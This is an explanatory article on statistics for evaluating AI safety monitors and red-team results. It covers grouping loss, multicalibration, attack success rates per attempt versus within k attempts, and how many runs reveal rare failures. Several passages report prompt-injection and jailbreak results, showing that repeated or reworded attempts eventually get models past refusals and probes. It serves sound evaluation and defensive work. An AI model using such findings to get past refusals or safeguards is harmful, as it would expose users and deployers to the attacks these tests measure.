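They recommend adding the two terms to the resolution, because relabelling the forecasts cannot easily remove them. The result, generalised resolution, changed much less with the number of bins than ordinary resolution did. The difference between the two measures how much skill is lost when users receive only the binned forecasts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, for example, issued seasonal probabilities in seven categories, such as 20–40%. An AI company that reduces a monitor's scores to "low", "medium" and "high" could measure its loss the same way.

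Narrower bins reduce the problem but contain fewer cases, so chance has more effect on the observed rate in each. In the Pacific example, the measured calibration error increased with the number of bins. An evaluator who compares two monitors should at least use the same bins for both and repeat the comparison with a different number of bins.

### Cases that share a score

Opposite errors can cancel even if every bin holds a single forecast value. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a program that tells everyone in a group that they have a 60% risk of cancer. The program is calibrated if 60% of them have cancer. But everyone in one half of the group could have cancer, and only 20% of the other half. The program would then understate the risk by 40 points for the first half and overstate it by 40 points for the second.

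This kind of error is called grouping loss. To define it, let S be the stated probability of a case and Y its outcome. Let C be the rate of the event among all cases with the same stated probability, and let Q be the true probability of the individual case, given everything that the forecaster could have known about it. For the Brier score, with E for the average over all cases,

E(S − Y)² = E(S − C)² + E(C − Q)² + E[Q(1 − Q)]

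The three parts are calibration error, grouping loss and irreducible uncertainty. Grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same stated probability. In the cancer example it is 0.4² = 0.16. Murphy's split cannot separate grouping loss from irreducible uncertainty, because its uncertainty term minus its resolution term equals the sum of the two.

Suppose a monitor predicts a 5% risk of failure for every prompt, but the true risk is 0% for half of the prompts and 10% for the other half. Failures occur on 5% of all prompts, so the calibration error is 0. The resolution is also 0, because the prediction is the same for every prompt. The Brier score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, of which 0.05² = 0.0025 is grouping loss and 0.0450 is irreducible. The table compares this monitor with one that predicts the two risks correctly and one that swaps them.

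| Stated risk | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Grouping loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every prompt | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |
| 0% and 10%, correctly | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.0450 | 0 |
| 0% and 10%, swapped | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.0550 | 0 |

The constant monitor's grouping loss is only about 5% of its Brier score, but it makes a large practical difference. Suppose 1,000 prompts lead to 50 failures and staff have time to review 500 of the prompts. With the constant monitor, they can only pick prompts at random and will catch about 25 failures. With the correct monitor, they will review the riskier half and catch all 50. With the swapped monitor, they would review the wrong half, but that error is easy to fix once someone compares the monitor's scores with the outcomes.

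High accuracy does not rule out grouping loss. Suppose a model states 70% confidence in a set of answers, half of which are 55% likely to be correct and half 85%. The model is calibrated, and a user who accepts any answer with a confidence above 50% makes the best choice every time. Yet every stated probability is wrong by 15 points. This error matters if the user needs a stricter threshold, such as 80%, because they would then reject the answers that are 85% likely to be correct.

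Grouping loss also depends on what counts as knowable. The prompts with a 10% risk might each fail on one run in ten, or one in ten of them might fail on every run and the rest never. In the second case, an evaluator who could tell the prompts apart would count the constant monitor's entire score of 0.0475 as grouping loss. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado make this dependence explicit by adding a fourth part to the formula, which covers differences in true risk that the available information does not reveal.

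### A lower bound from regions

Grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody knows the true probability of each case. Perez-Lebel and colleagues measure part of it by dividing cases with similar scores into regions of similar inputs and comparing how often the event occurs in each region. For example, a model might state 70% for cases that are positive 60% of the time in one region and 80% in another. If the regions are equally large, the variance of the two rates is 0.1² = 0.01. Differences within a region can only add to this, so the grouping loss is at least 0.01.

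The raw variance tends to be too high for two reasons, and each needs a correction. First, a bin contains a range of scores, so some of the variation within it comes from real differences that the scores already reflect. Second, the regions' measured rates differ partly by chance. If an evaluator randomly divides 20 prompts with an identical 5% risk into two groups of ten, the expected variance between the groups' measured rates is about 0.0024, nearly as much as the constant monitor's real grouping loss. To avoid fitting this noise, Perez-Lebel and colleagues choose the regions with one part of the data and measure the rates on another.

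They applied the method to 15 pretrained image classifiers. On ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects, most had substantial grouping loss. One classifier, ConvNeXt Tiny, was well calibrated after the researchers adjusted its scores, yet it was strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another. They found similar effects on corrupted photographs but little or none on ordinary ones.

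The results for language were similar. The researchers tested a version of BART, a language model from 2019, that had been fine-tuned on five topics from a question-and-answer site. They detected grouping loss on five new topics but not on the original five. These results suggest that grouping loss is worse on unfamiliar inputs, so a calibration check on familiar prompts may be a poor guide to a monitor's behaviour on a new kind of attack. The method provides only a lower bound on grouping loss, so a low estimate does not show that a model is free of it.

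### Three confidence signals with similar calibration

Researchers can estimate a language model's confidence by asking the model to state it, by sampling several answers and checking how far they agree, or by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared all three on questions about facts and mathematics, using five Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

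The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.036 for verbal confidence, 0.043 for agreement among ten sampled answers and 0.037 for the probe. These differences could be due to chance, which contradicted the researchers' prediction that agreement would be the best calibrated. Not every signal was available for every question, so the three figures come from different sets of questions. On the 842 questions with all three signals, the differences were larger.

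| Signal | ECE (15 bins) | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.0366 | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
| Internal probe | 0.0500 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 |
| Agreement among answers | 0.0704 | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 |

Verbal confidence had the best ECE but the worst Brier score. Agreement had the worst ECE, but its resolution was twice that of verbal confidence, enough to give it a better Brier score. The models answered only 28% of these questions correctly, and verbal confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near that rate. After recalibration, verbal confidence never rose above 50% in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set.

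The table also contains a small example of the within-bin terms. At a base rate of 28.15%, the uncertainty is 0.2023. Adding verbal confidence's calibration error to this and subtracting its resolution gives 0.1724, which is 0.0011 more than its Brier score.

Verbal confidence also had a more basic problem, which was that different ways of measuring it barely agreed. Ghosh and colleagues asked models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels, and a choice between answering and passing. The correlations between the formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. In the number format, 13,121 of 15,000 responses stated a confidence of 90 or more. The models still passed on 27% of those questions when a correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost two.

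These results come from small models in one family, and the 842 questions cover only ten of the study's 30 combinations. Agreement also takes about ten times as much computation. The results still show that evaluators can't choose a confidence signal by its ECE alone, but agreement may not be the best signal for larger models.

### Hidden regions in language models

Resolution measures how well a signal separates cases overall, but it doesn't show which kinds of question the signal gets wrong. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for groups of inputs on which a model is consistently overconfident or underconfident, without defining the groups in advance. They calculated the error on each item as the outcome minus the model's stated confidence. They then trained a small network to place items near each other if their errors tended to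 have the same sign, and averaged the errors of neighbouring items. In a test on artificial data with three clusters, overall calibration looked nearly perfect because opposite errors cancelled, but the errors estimated by this method had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones.

The evaluation covered 48 model-benchmark pairs, from 12 language models and four benchmarks. For each pair, the method found an overconfident region and an underconfident region. In 18 pairs, the calibration error in the worse region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06, measured with a smoothed version of ECE. On average, the worse region contained 41% of the test items.

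In the HH-RLHF benchmark, a model judges which of two responses people preferred for being helpful and harmless. Qwen3-8B appeared only moderately miscalibrated overall, but the method found large regions with much stronger errors in opposite directions. The benchmark's own division into "helpful" and "harmless" items did not fully capture these regions. Evaluators who use a language model as a grader could face the same problem.

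A search for the worst region will find one even in random data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore shuffled the training and validation labels and repeated the whole search 20 times for each of six pairs. For Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF, the gap between the worse region and the overall figure was 0.135 with the real labels and averaged 0.063 with shuffled ones. In three of the other pairs, shuffling reduced the gap to nearly zero. The regions in these six pairs appear to be real, but for Qwen3-8B, noise alone produces an average gap nearly half as large as the reported one. The researchers chose these six pairs because they had already found moderate or high variation in them, so the audit provides less evidence about the other 42.

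It is unclear whether larger models have less of this problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that the variation increased with size in several model families. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) reports substantial grouping loss in language models that answered questions, but the loss decreased with size and with instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Both findings could be right. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied only models without instruction tuning, and their measure of variation, unlike grouping loss, includes ordinary calibration errors that differ from one confidence level to another.

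### What recalibration can repair

Developers often recalibrate a model by replacing each confidence score with a better one. Temperature scaling does this with a single adjustable number. Isotonic regression fits a curve that never decreases, so a higher original score never ends up below a lower one. Both methods give the same new score to any two cases that had the same old score, so neither can separate them.

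*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that states 90% confidence in every answer. It is right 80% of the time, and all its mistakes come from confusing minutes with hours. Recalibrating its confidence to 80% lowers the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16 and the ECE to zero. The remaining 0.16 is all grouping loss. Anyone who knew which questions involved the conversion could predict every mistake, but the recalibrated confidence is the same for every question.

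Preserving the order of the scores can also make a correction less accurate. The monitor that swaps 0% and 10% needs a correction that reverses its scores. Isotonic regression cannot reverse them, so its best correction is to assign 5% to every prompt. This gives a Brier score of 0.0475, compared with 0.0450 if the scores were reversed. Dey and colleagues call the difference the pooling gap.

Researchers measured how much information a single confidence score loses in four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a richer predictor on its answer probabilities and internal activations, then converted the prediction into an order-preserving function of the original confidence score. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the conversion raised the Brier score, a measure of prediction error, by 0.012 to 0.017 in all four models. On ARC, a set of science questions, the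 increase was clear in only one model.

A better Brier score does not always lead to better decisions. Dey and colleagues considered a user who loses 0.10 by having an answer reviewed and 1 by accepting a wrong one, and who should therefore accept only answers with at least 90% confidence. On a set of mathematics problems, an adjustment lowered one model's highest confidence from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of answers the user would accept fell from 73% to zero.

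Since recalibration leaves some errors in place, Dey and colleagues also developed a test for them, which checks whether errors on similar prompts tend to have the same sign. In a controlled experiment, two subgroups had opposite errors that cancelled at every score. Their test detected these errors, while a test that used only the scores did not. Their test can find only errors related to the features the evaluator gives it, so passing does not prove that a score is sound.

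Charpentier and Fernandes Machado conclude that each part of the Brier score needs its own remedy. Recalibration reduces calibration error. Reducing grouping loss requires a score that retains more information about each case, and reducing the irreducible part requires better data or more informative inputs.

They also warn that combining calibrated predictors can produce a miscalibrated one. Suppose a risky topic and an unusual language each add 10 percentage points to a prompt's risk, so that four equally common kinds of prompt have risks of 0%, 10%, 10% and 20%. A monitor that uses only the topic predicts 5% or 15% and is perfectly calibrated, as is one that uses only the language. But the average of their predictions is 5% for prompts with no risk and 15% for prompts with a 20% risk. This average still has a better Brier score than either monitor, because the gain in resolution (0.0025)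 is larger than the new calibration error (0.00125), which recalibration can remove.

### Multicalibration and its limits

A stricter standard requires calibration within many groups as well as overall. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced this standard, called multicalibration, in 2018. The groups can overlap, so one prompt may count as medical, Spanish and long. If an evaluator includes the two halves of the prompts from the table as groups, the constant 5% monitor fails because it is off by five points in each half.

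Evaluators can measure multicalibration error in different ways. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) uses the largest value, over all the groups, of

|E[(Y − S) · c]|

where c is 1 for cases in the group and 0 for the others. (More general versions allow other weights.) Because the average runs over all the cases, the size of a group affects the result. A group with 1% of the prompts and an error of 50 points contributes 0.005, while one with 20% of the prompts and an error of 5 points contributes 0.01. This is dilution again, and *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) warns that small groups can have large calibration errors that barely register in a measure of this kind. Dividing each error by the share of cases in its group solves the problem but makes the results for small groups noisier.

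Multicalibration also protects only the groups that someone has included. If medicine is one group, a model's confidence will be right on average for medical questions, but it may still be too high for drug doses and too low for anatomy. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why companies have made little use of multicalibration: groups must be specified by hand, the methods do not scale to large systems, and they risk making other measures of performance worse. The paper's own method, developed mostly by researchers at Meta, aims to avoid all three problems.

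Other researchers look for the groups in the data. In *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) recalibrated language models separately for different groups and reported that this reduced bias against minority groups. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used their estimated errors to correct confidence region by region, which improved calibration in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions without making it worse elsewhere. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved overall calibration but often worsened it in regions that were already well calibrated.

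Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that guarantees for each individual case are generally impossible, so using smaller and smaller groups will not generally produce them. An evaluator usually sees each case once, and the outcome is either 0 or 1. Suppose 5% of a large set of prompts lead to a failure. Every prompt may have had a 5% risk, or 5% of the prompts may have been certain to fail and the rest certain to pass. If the failures follow no pattern in the prompts, the evaluator cannot tell these possibilities apart from one outcome per prompt. Any method that groups similar prompts has to assume that they have similar risks. Running each test prompt many times would show which possibility holds for those prompts, but a monitor in live use also has to score prompts that nobody has tested.

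## Failure probability per item and repeated attempts

AI evaluators can estimate how often a model fails on a particular prompt by running that prompt many times, each in a new conversation, and counting the failures. A weather forecaster can't check a 5% chance of rain on a particular Tuesday this way, because that Tuesday happens only once. If a model fails on 10 of 50 runs, its failure probability on that prompt is about 20%, give or take 11 points.

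### Two models with a 5% failure rate

Suppose model A has a 5% chance of failing each item, while model B always fails on 5% of the items and never fails on the rest. An evaluator who picks 1,000 items at random and runs each one once will see about 50 failures from either model. The number of failures also varies by the same amount from one random set of items to the next, so the evaluator cannot tell the two models apart from the pass and fail results alone.

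Write p for the failure probability of an item and p̄ for its mean over all items. One run on a randomly chosen item fails with probability p̄, so its mark (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass) has a variance of p̄(1 − p̄). That variance has two parts:

- mean of p(1 − p) = p̄ − mean of p²
- variance of p = mean of p² − p̄²

Adding them cancels the mean of p² and leaves p̄ − p̄², so

p̄(1 − p̄) = mean of p(1 − p) + variance of p

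The mean of p(1 − p) is the within-item variance, which comes from differences between runs of the same item. The variance of p is the between-item variance. Both models have a total variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, which is entirely within items for model A and entirely between items for model B. An evaluation with one run per item can estimate only the total.

A second run is enough to tell the models apart. The chance that a model fails a random item twice is the mean of p², which equals p̄² plus the variance of p across items. Out of 1,000 items, model A will fail two or three twice, and model B about 50. The table adds a model C, which fails half the time on 10% of the items and never on the others. The last four columns show the share of items that each model has failed at least once.

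| Model | Within-item variance | Between-item variance | 1 run | 2 runs | 20 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0475 | 0 | 5% | 9.8% | 64% | 99% |
| B | 0 | 0.0475 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| C | 0.0250 | 0.0225 | 5% | 7.5% | 10% | 10% |

Which model is worst depends on who uses it. Model A is the weakest against someone who can keep trying, because almost any request will eventually succeed. Model B is worse for a user whose ordinary question is among the 5% that fail, since asking again never helps. But model B is probably easier to repair, because the same items fail every time and developers can look for what they have in common. If a million people each ask one random question once, all three models give about 50,000 bad answers.

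The split also affects how an evaluator should spend a testing budget. With n random items and k runs of each, the variance of the measured failure rate is

(variance of p + mean of p(1 − p) / k) / n

For model B, 1,000 items run once give a standard error of 0.7 points, while 100 items run ten times give 2.2 points. For model A, the standard error is 0.7 points either way. An evaluator who wants only the average should therefore use more items rather than repeat them. Repeated runs show which items fail and how often, but they can create false confidence in the average. Model B gets the same score every time it repeats the same 100 items, so error bars based on those repeats would have zero width, although another 100 items could easily have given a failure rate of 3% or 7%.

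### Three attack success rates

Red-teamers usually make many attempts at the same behaviour, so the difference between models A and B matters a great deal to them. An "attack success rate" can be any of three quantities:

- per attempt: successful attempts / all attempts
- per behaviour: behaviours with at least one success / all behaviours
- within k attempts: the mean over behaviours of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is now the chance that one attempt succeeds

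The rate per behaviour is the rate within k attempts, where k is however many the testers had time for, so it means little unless k is reported.

Testers can use one set of n attempts at a behaviour to calculate the success rate within k attempts for any k up to n. If c of the n attempts succeeded, the chance that a random k of them include at least one success is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 2 successes in 200 attempts, the success rate within 10 attempts is 9.8%.

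For a given average success rate per attempt, p̄, the average probability of at least one success in k attempts is highest when every behaviour is equally vulnerable, as with model A. That maximum is 1 − (1 − p̄)ᵏ. A result far below it means that the successes cluster in a few behaviours.

Ranking models by their failure rate per attempt can give the opposite order to ranking them by the share of behaviours on which they fail at least once in repeated attempts. Model A gives way on 4% of attempts at every behaviour. Model B has a higher average rate per attempt, but its failures are concentrated in a few behaviours. Model A therefore looks safer per attempt, but within 20 attempts it gives way at least once on 56% of behaviours, compared with 5% for model B.

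Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows a similar pattern and reports both kinds of rate. The tests cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material an agent will read, such as an email. An automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan made 200 attempts on each scenario. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it acts, and the safeguards are probes that inspect incoming material for hidden instructions.

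| Test | Model | Success per attempt | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, no probes | Fable 5, with thinking | 2.50% | 6 of 14 |
| Computer use, no probes | Opus 5, without thinking | 3.57% | 4 of 14 |
| Coding, with probes | Fable 5.1, with thinking | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Coding, with probes | Sonnet 5, with thinking | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |
| Coding, no probes | Opus 5, with thinking | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
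| Coding, with probes | Opus 5, with thinking | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

In the computer-use test, attacks on Fable 5 succeeded about 70 times in 2,800 attempts, spread over six scenarios. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded about 100 times, but in only four scenarios. The ranking of Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 in the coding test also reverses between the two rates, but this depends on a single scenario and could easily be chance. The two rates can also differ widely as measures of a safeguard. In the last two rows, the probes cut the success rate per attempt by four fifths, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

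Anthropic cautions that small differences at very low rates may be noise. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 2,800 computer-use attempts against Fable 5.1 and in 5 against Opus 5 with thinking. If the models were equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, seven successful attacks would split at least this unevenly about 45% of the time.

### Success by number of attempts

The same system card reports success within 1, 10 and 15 attempts on a separate Gray Swan benchmark of 37 scenarios.

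| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The strongest model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's 1.0% is an average over 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, rates that model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it covers.

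At rates this low, 15 attempts reveal little about clustering. If every scenario had a 0.4% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be about 5.8%. Opus 5's reported 4.8% is lower, but rounding of the 0.4% figure could account for most of the gap.

Clustering is much easier to see in older results with higher rates and more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success in every case, the rate would be 38% within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. In over a third of the cases, all hundred attempts failed, so most of the successes must have come from the other cases.

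VentureBeat reported on the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. In computer use with thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had risen to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If every item had the same 17.8% chance of success on each attempt, the rate would have reached 98% after 20 attempts. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

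These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. Real attackers learn from failures and change their approach, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed. But Anthropic points out that attackers outside a test usually don't know the target system in detail, and that repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. The relevant k may be far higher for a public chatbot, where anyone can try again, than for an agent inside a company.

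Developers also repeat ordinary harmful requests, but they may publish only the average. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 received 61 malicious coding requests ten times each, without the additional safeguards that the company may use in deployment. It refused in 90.3% of the 610 runs and failed to refuse in the other 59. The average would be the same whether those 59 runs came from six requests that the model almost never refused or from 59 requests that it failed to refuse once each, so readers would need the raw data to tell which happened.

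### Changing the seed and temperature

Language models generate text partly at random. The temperature setting controls the amount of randomness. At 0, the model always produces the most likely next piece of text, and higher settings add more randomness. The seed is a number that starts the random sequence, so a new seed normally gives a new response.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 20 times each, using five seeds at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1. The requests came from two standard red-teaming benchmarks, with no added attack text. A larger Llama model graded each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. It graded 83.1% of responses as refusals, 10.9% as partial help and 5.9% as full compliance. But 32% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs, and for 14.3% of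 the requests, the most common label appeared in fewer than 16 runs.

The 32% figure depends heavily on the grader and the labels. Larsen also tested three other small models and regraded all the responses with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Models | Grading | Requests that changed label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B | All responses | 26.8% |
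| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B | Only responses on which both graders agreed | 17.5% |
| All four models | Three labels | 24.9% |
| All four models | Partial help counts as compliance | 17.8% |
| All four models | Partial help counts as refusal | 11.4% |

The last figure is the most relevant to serious failures, because it covers requests on which a model complied fully in some runs but not in others. Larsen warns against treating the drop from 26.8% to 17.5% as a measure of grader mistakes. Graders tend to disagree about borderline responses, so removing disagreements can also remove real changes in the model's behaviour.

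A model's refusal rate was a poor indicator of its consistency. Qwen 3 8B had the highest refusal rate (92.5%) but also the highest share of requests with changing labels (27.7%), while Gemma 3 12B had the lowest of both (78.5% and 18.4%).

The inconsistency also clustered by topic. Llama 3.1 8B complied fully in 45.9% of its responses to 112 requests involving copyright, and 89% of those requests fell below the 16-run threshold. On these figures, copyright requests accounted for nearly all of the model's full compliance and most of its highly inconsistent requests. None of the 15 requests about self-harm fell below the threshold. The 32% therefore can't be taken as the share of weapons or hacking requests that sometimes succeed.

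Higher temperatures made Llama less consistent. Across five seeds at each temperature, the share of requests whose labels changed rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Some variation remains at temperature 0 because of small differences in how the hardware performs arithmetic. Llama gave five identical responses to 73.4% of the requests, while Qwen 2.5 did so for 17.6%.

The grader adds its own variation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku graded identical Llama responses twice, its labels differed 0.44% of the time. If that noise affected all requests equally, about 4% of consistent requests would appear to change in 20 runs. For Qwen 2.5 responses, the labels differed 3.61% of the time. Evenly spread noise would make 31% of requests appear to change, but only 26.3% did, so the grader's noise must also cluster in certain responses.

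Larsen also asked how many runs an evaluator needs. A single run of Llama 3.1 8B gave the same label as the majority of all 20 runs for 92.5% of requests. Three runs raised the agreement to 95.1%, five to 96.3% and ten to 97.8%. These figures are somewhat too high, because the smaller samples come from the same 20 runs that determine the majority. More importantly, the majority label is the wrong target for rare or occasional failures. If a model complies in 8 of 20 runs, its majority label is "refusal", so a single refusal counts as correct despite a failure probability of 40%.

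All four models have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) proposes repeated runs as a stress test for safety and notes that most earlier studies of repeated prompts only described the variation.

### Rewording the request

Two studies that included larger models reworded prompts instead of repeating them exactly. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, started with about 65 harmful requests that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had each refused, and tried 25 variations of each. GPT-4o refused 95.63% of the variations and GPT-4.1 refused 94.72%. But for 27.7% of the original requests, GPT-4o gave at least partial help on one or more variations. For GPT-4.1, the share was 31.8%.

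If the failures had been evenly spread, those shares would have been about 67% and 74%. Both models are therefore closer to model C than to model A. They failed most often on requests for ransomware-related text, where GPT-4o failed on 16% of variations and GPT-4.1 on 24%. Neither model failed on any request in the malware code category. Some variations also changed the level of detail requested, so the results mix inconsistency with reasonable responses to different questions.

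Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) controlled meaning more strictly in *Same Question, Different Answers*, using two automatic checks to reject paraphrases that asked for something different. They tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. Average accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 points, but up to 23% of questions switched between correct and incorrect. GPT-3.5 scored 52.3% on the original wording of TruthfulQA, a factual benchmark, and 52.7% when the majority answer across all wordings counted, but its answers to 30.8% of the questions received conflicting labels.

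In these capability tests, two of the measures Faghih and colleagues used were the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once and the share that it answers correctly every time. A safety evaluator can count failures in the same two ways. After 20 runs, model A has failed 64% of items at least once and practically none every time, while model B has failed 5% on both measures.

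The same distinction applies to success. The earlier figure of 42% for three passes in a row is for an agent with a 75% chance of passing each task. If the agent instead always passes three quarters of its tasks and always fails the rest, the figure is 75%.

### The noise floor

Repeated runs can also make an item's failure probability appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose an item has a 50% failure probability on both the old and new versions of a model, and a developer runs it ten times on each. If the old version happens to fail four times and the new one six, the failure rate appears to have risen by 20 percentage points.

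The average size of this false change is easy to calculate. Add the number of failures on the old version to the number of passes on the new one. The total behaves like the number of heads in 20 coin tosses, and its distance from 10 is the gap between the two failure counts. The average distance is 10 × C(20, 10)/2²⁰ = 1.76, so an unchanged item appears to change by about 18 percentage points on average. This is the noise floor. For larger numbers of runs, a good approximation is

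average false change ≈ 1.13 × √(p(1 − p)/k)

where k is the number of runs on each side.

| Runs on each side | Item with p = 50% | Item with p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 9.5 points |
| 10 | 17.6 points | 6.6 points |
| 50 | 8.0 points | 3.4 points |
| 100 | 5.6 points | 2.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points | 0.8 points |

Halving the noise floor takes about four times as many runs. The floor also depends on the within-item variance, so two models with the same failure rate can have very different floors. With ten runs on each side, every item for model A has a noise floor of 6.6 points, which is more than the item's actual failure probability, while the noise floor for model B is zero.

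Chance is even more misleading when evaluators look for the items that changed the most. Among 100 items whose failure probability stays at 50%, about four will appear to change by 50 percentage points or more after ten runs on each side of the comparison, and about one will appear to change by at least 60. A developer who investigates the "worst regressions" on such a list may spend days trying to explain random variation.

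Subtracting the noise floor from an average absolute change doesn't give the true average change, because real changes and noise don't simply add up. Squared changes are more convenient. If f₁ and f₂ are the measured failure rates on the two versions, then

(f₁ − f₂)² − f₁(1 − f₁)/(k − 1) − f₂(1 − f₂)/(k − 1)

is, on average, equal to the square of the true change. The result for a single item is very noisy and can be negative, but the mean over many items is useful. (A permutation test, which shuffles the runs between the two versions, is another way to find out how much change chance alone would produce.)

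### How many runs a rare failure needs

Passing every run does not prove that a model never fails. If an item has failure probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper 95% limit on the failure probability:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Runs without a failure | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
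| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

One run without a failure rules out almost no values of an item's failure probability. If one failure occurs in n runs, the 95% upper limit on that probability is about 4.7/n, and with two failures it is about 6.3/n. An evaluator needs about 3/p runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure with probability p. Measuring p with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes roughly 100 failures, or 100/p runs, which is a million runs for a failure that occurs once in 10,000.

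The n in the 3/n rule must also count the unit whose failure rate the evaluator wants to estimate. In one browser test, Anthropic made ten attempts on each of 110 scenarios, and none succeeded against Fable 5.1 with its strongest safeguards. Treating all 1,100 attempts as independent gives an upper limit of 0.27% per attempt. But if the evaluator wants to estimate the share of new scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed, there are only 110 observations, and the upper limit is 2.7%. The 2.7% limit still assumes that new scenarios resemble the tested ones, which people chose by hand.

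Selection can cause a bigger problem. In a coding test, a classifier sent most of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded, which put the upper limit on its attack success rate at 0.8%. But that limit doesn't apply to the requests the classifier sent to the older model, which may well have been the most dangerous.

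Rare failures matter because popular models receive so many queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output on each. Such a model would produce one harmful output a day on average, and at least one on about 63% of days.

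They measured such failures directly by sending 313 undisguised harmful requests to five small open models. Each model first answered every request once, always choosing the most likely next token, and then answered each request 10,000 times at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful response.

| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
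| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after about 1,000 samples per request. The two columns also differ in temperature, so part of the overall increase may come from the higher temperature.

Grader mistakes become a serious problem with this many samples. A grader that wrongly marks one safe response in 10,000 as harmful would flag at least one response to 63% of requests, even if the model never failed. The Olmo result suggests that the grader was more accurate than that, because even if all of Olmo's apparent failures were random false alarms, the false-alarm rate would be about 1 in 50,000. The grader may still make more mistakes on other models, whose responses could be harder to judge.

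*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how much the grader can affect results. A model answered 50 unaltered requests 100 times each, and the share of requests with at least one apparent success was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on which of three grading methods was used. Some methods count an incoherent response as a success because it contains no refusal. An evaluator who reports success within k attempts should therefore check the apparent successes by hand, or correct the rate for known grader errors, before drawing conclusions from a large k.

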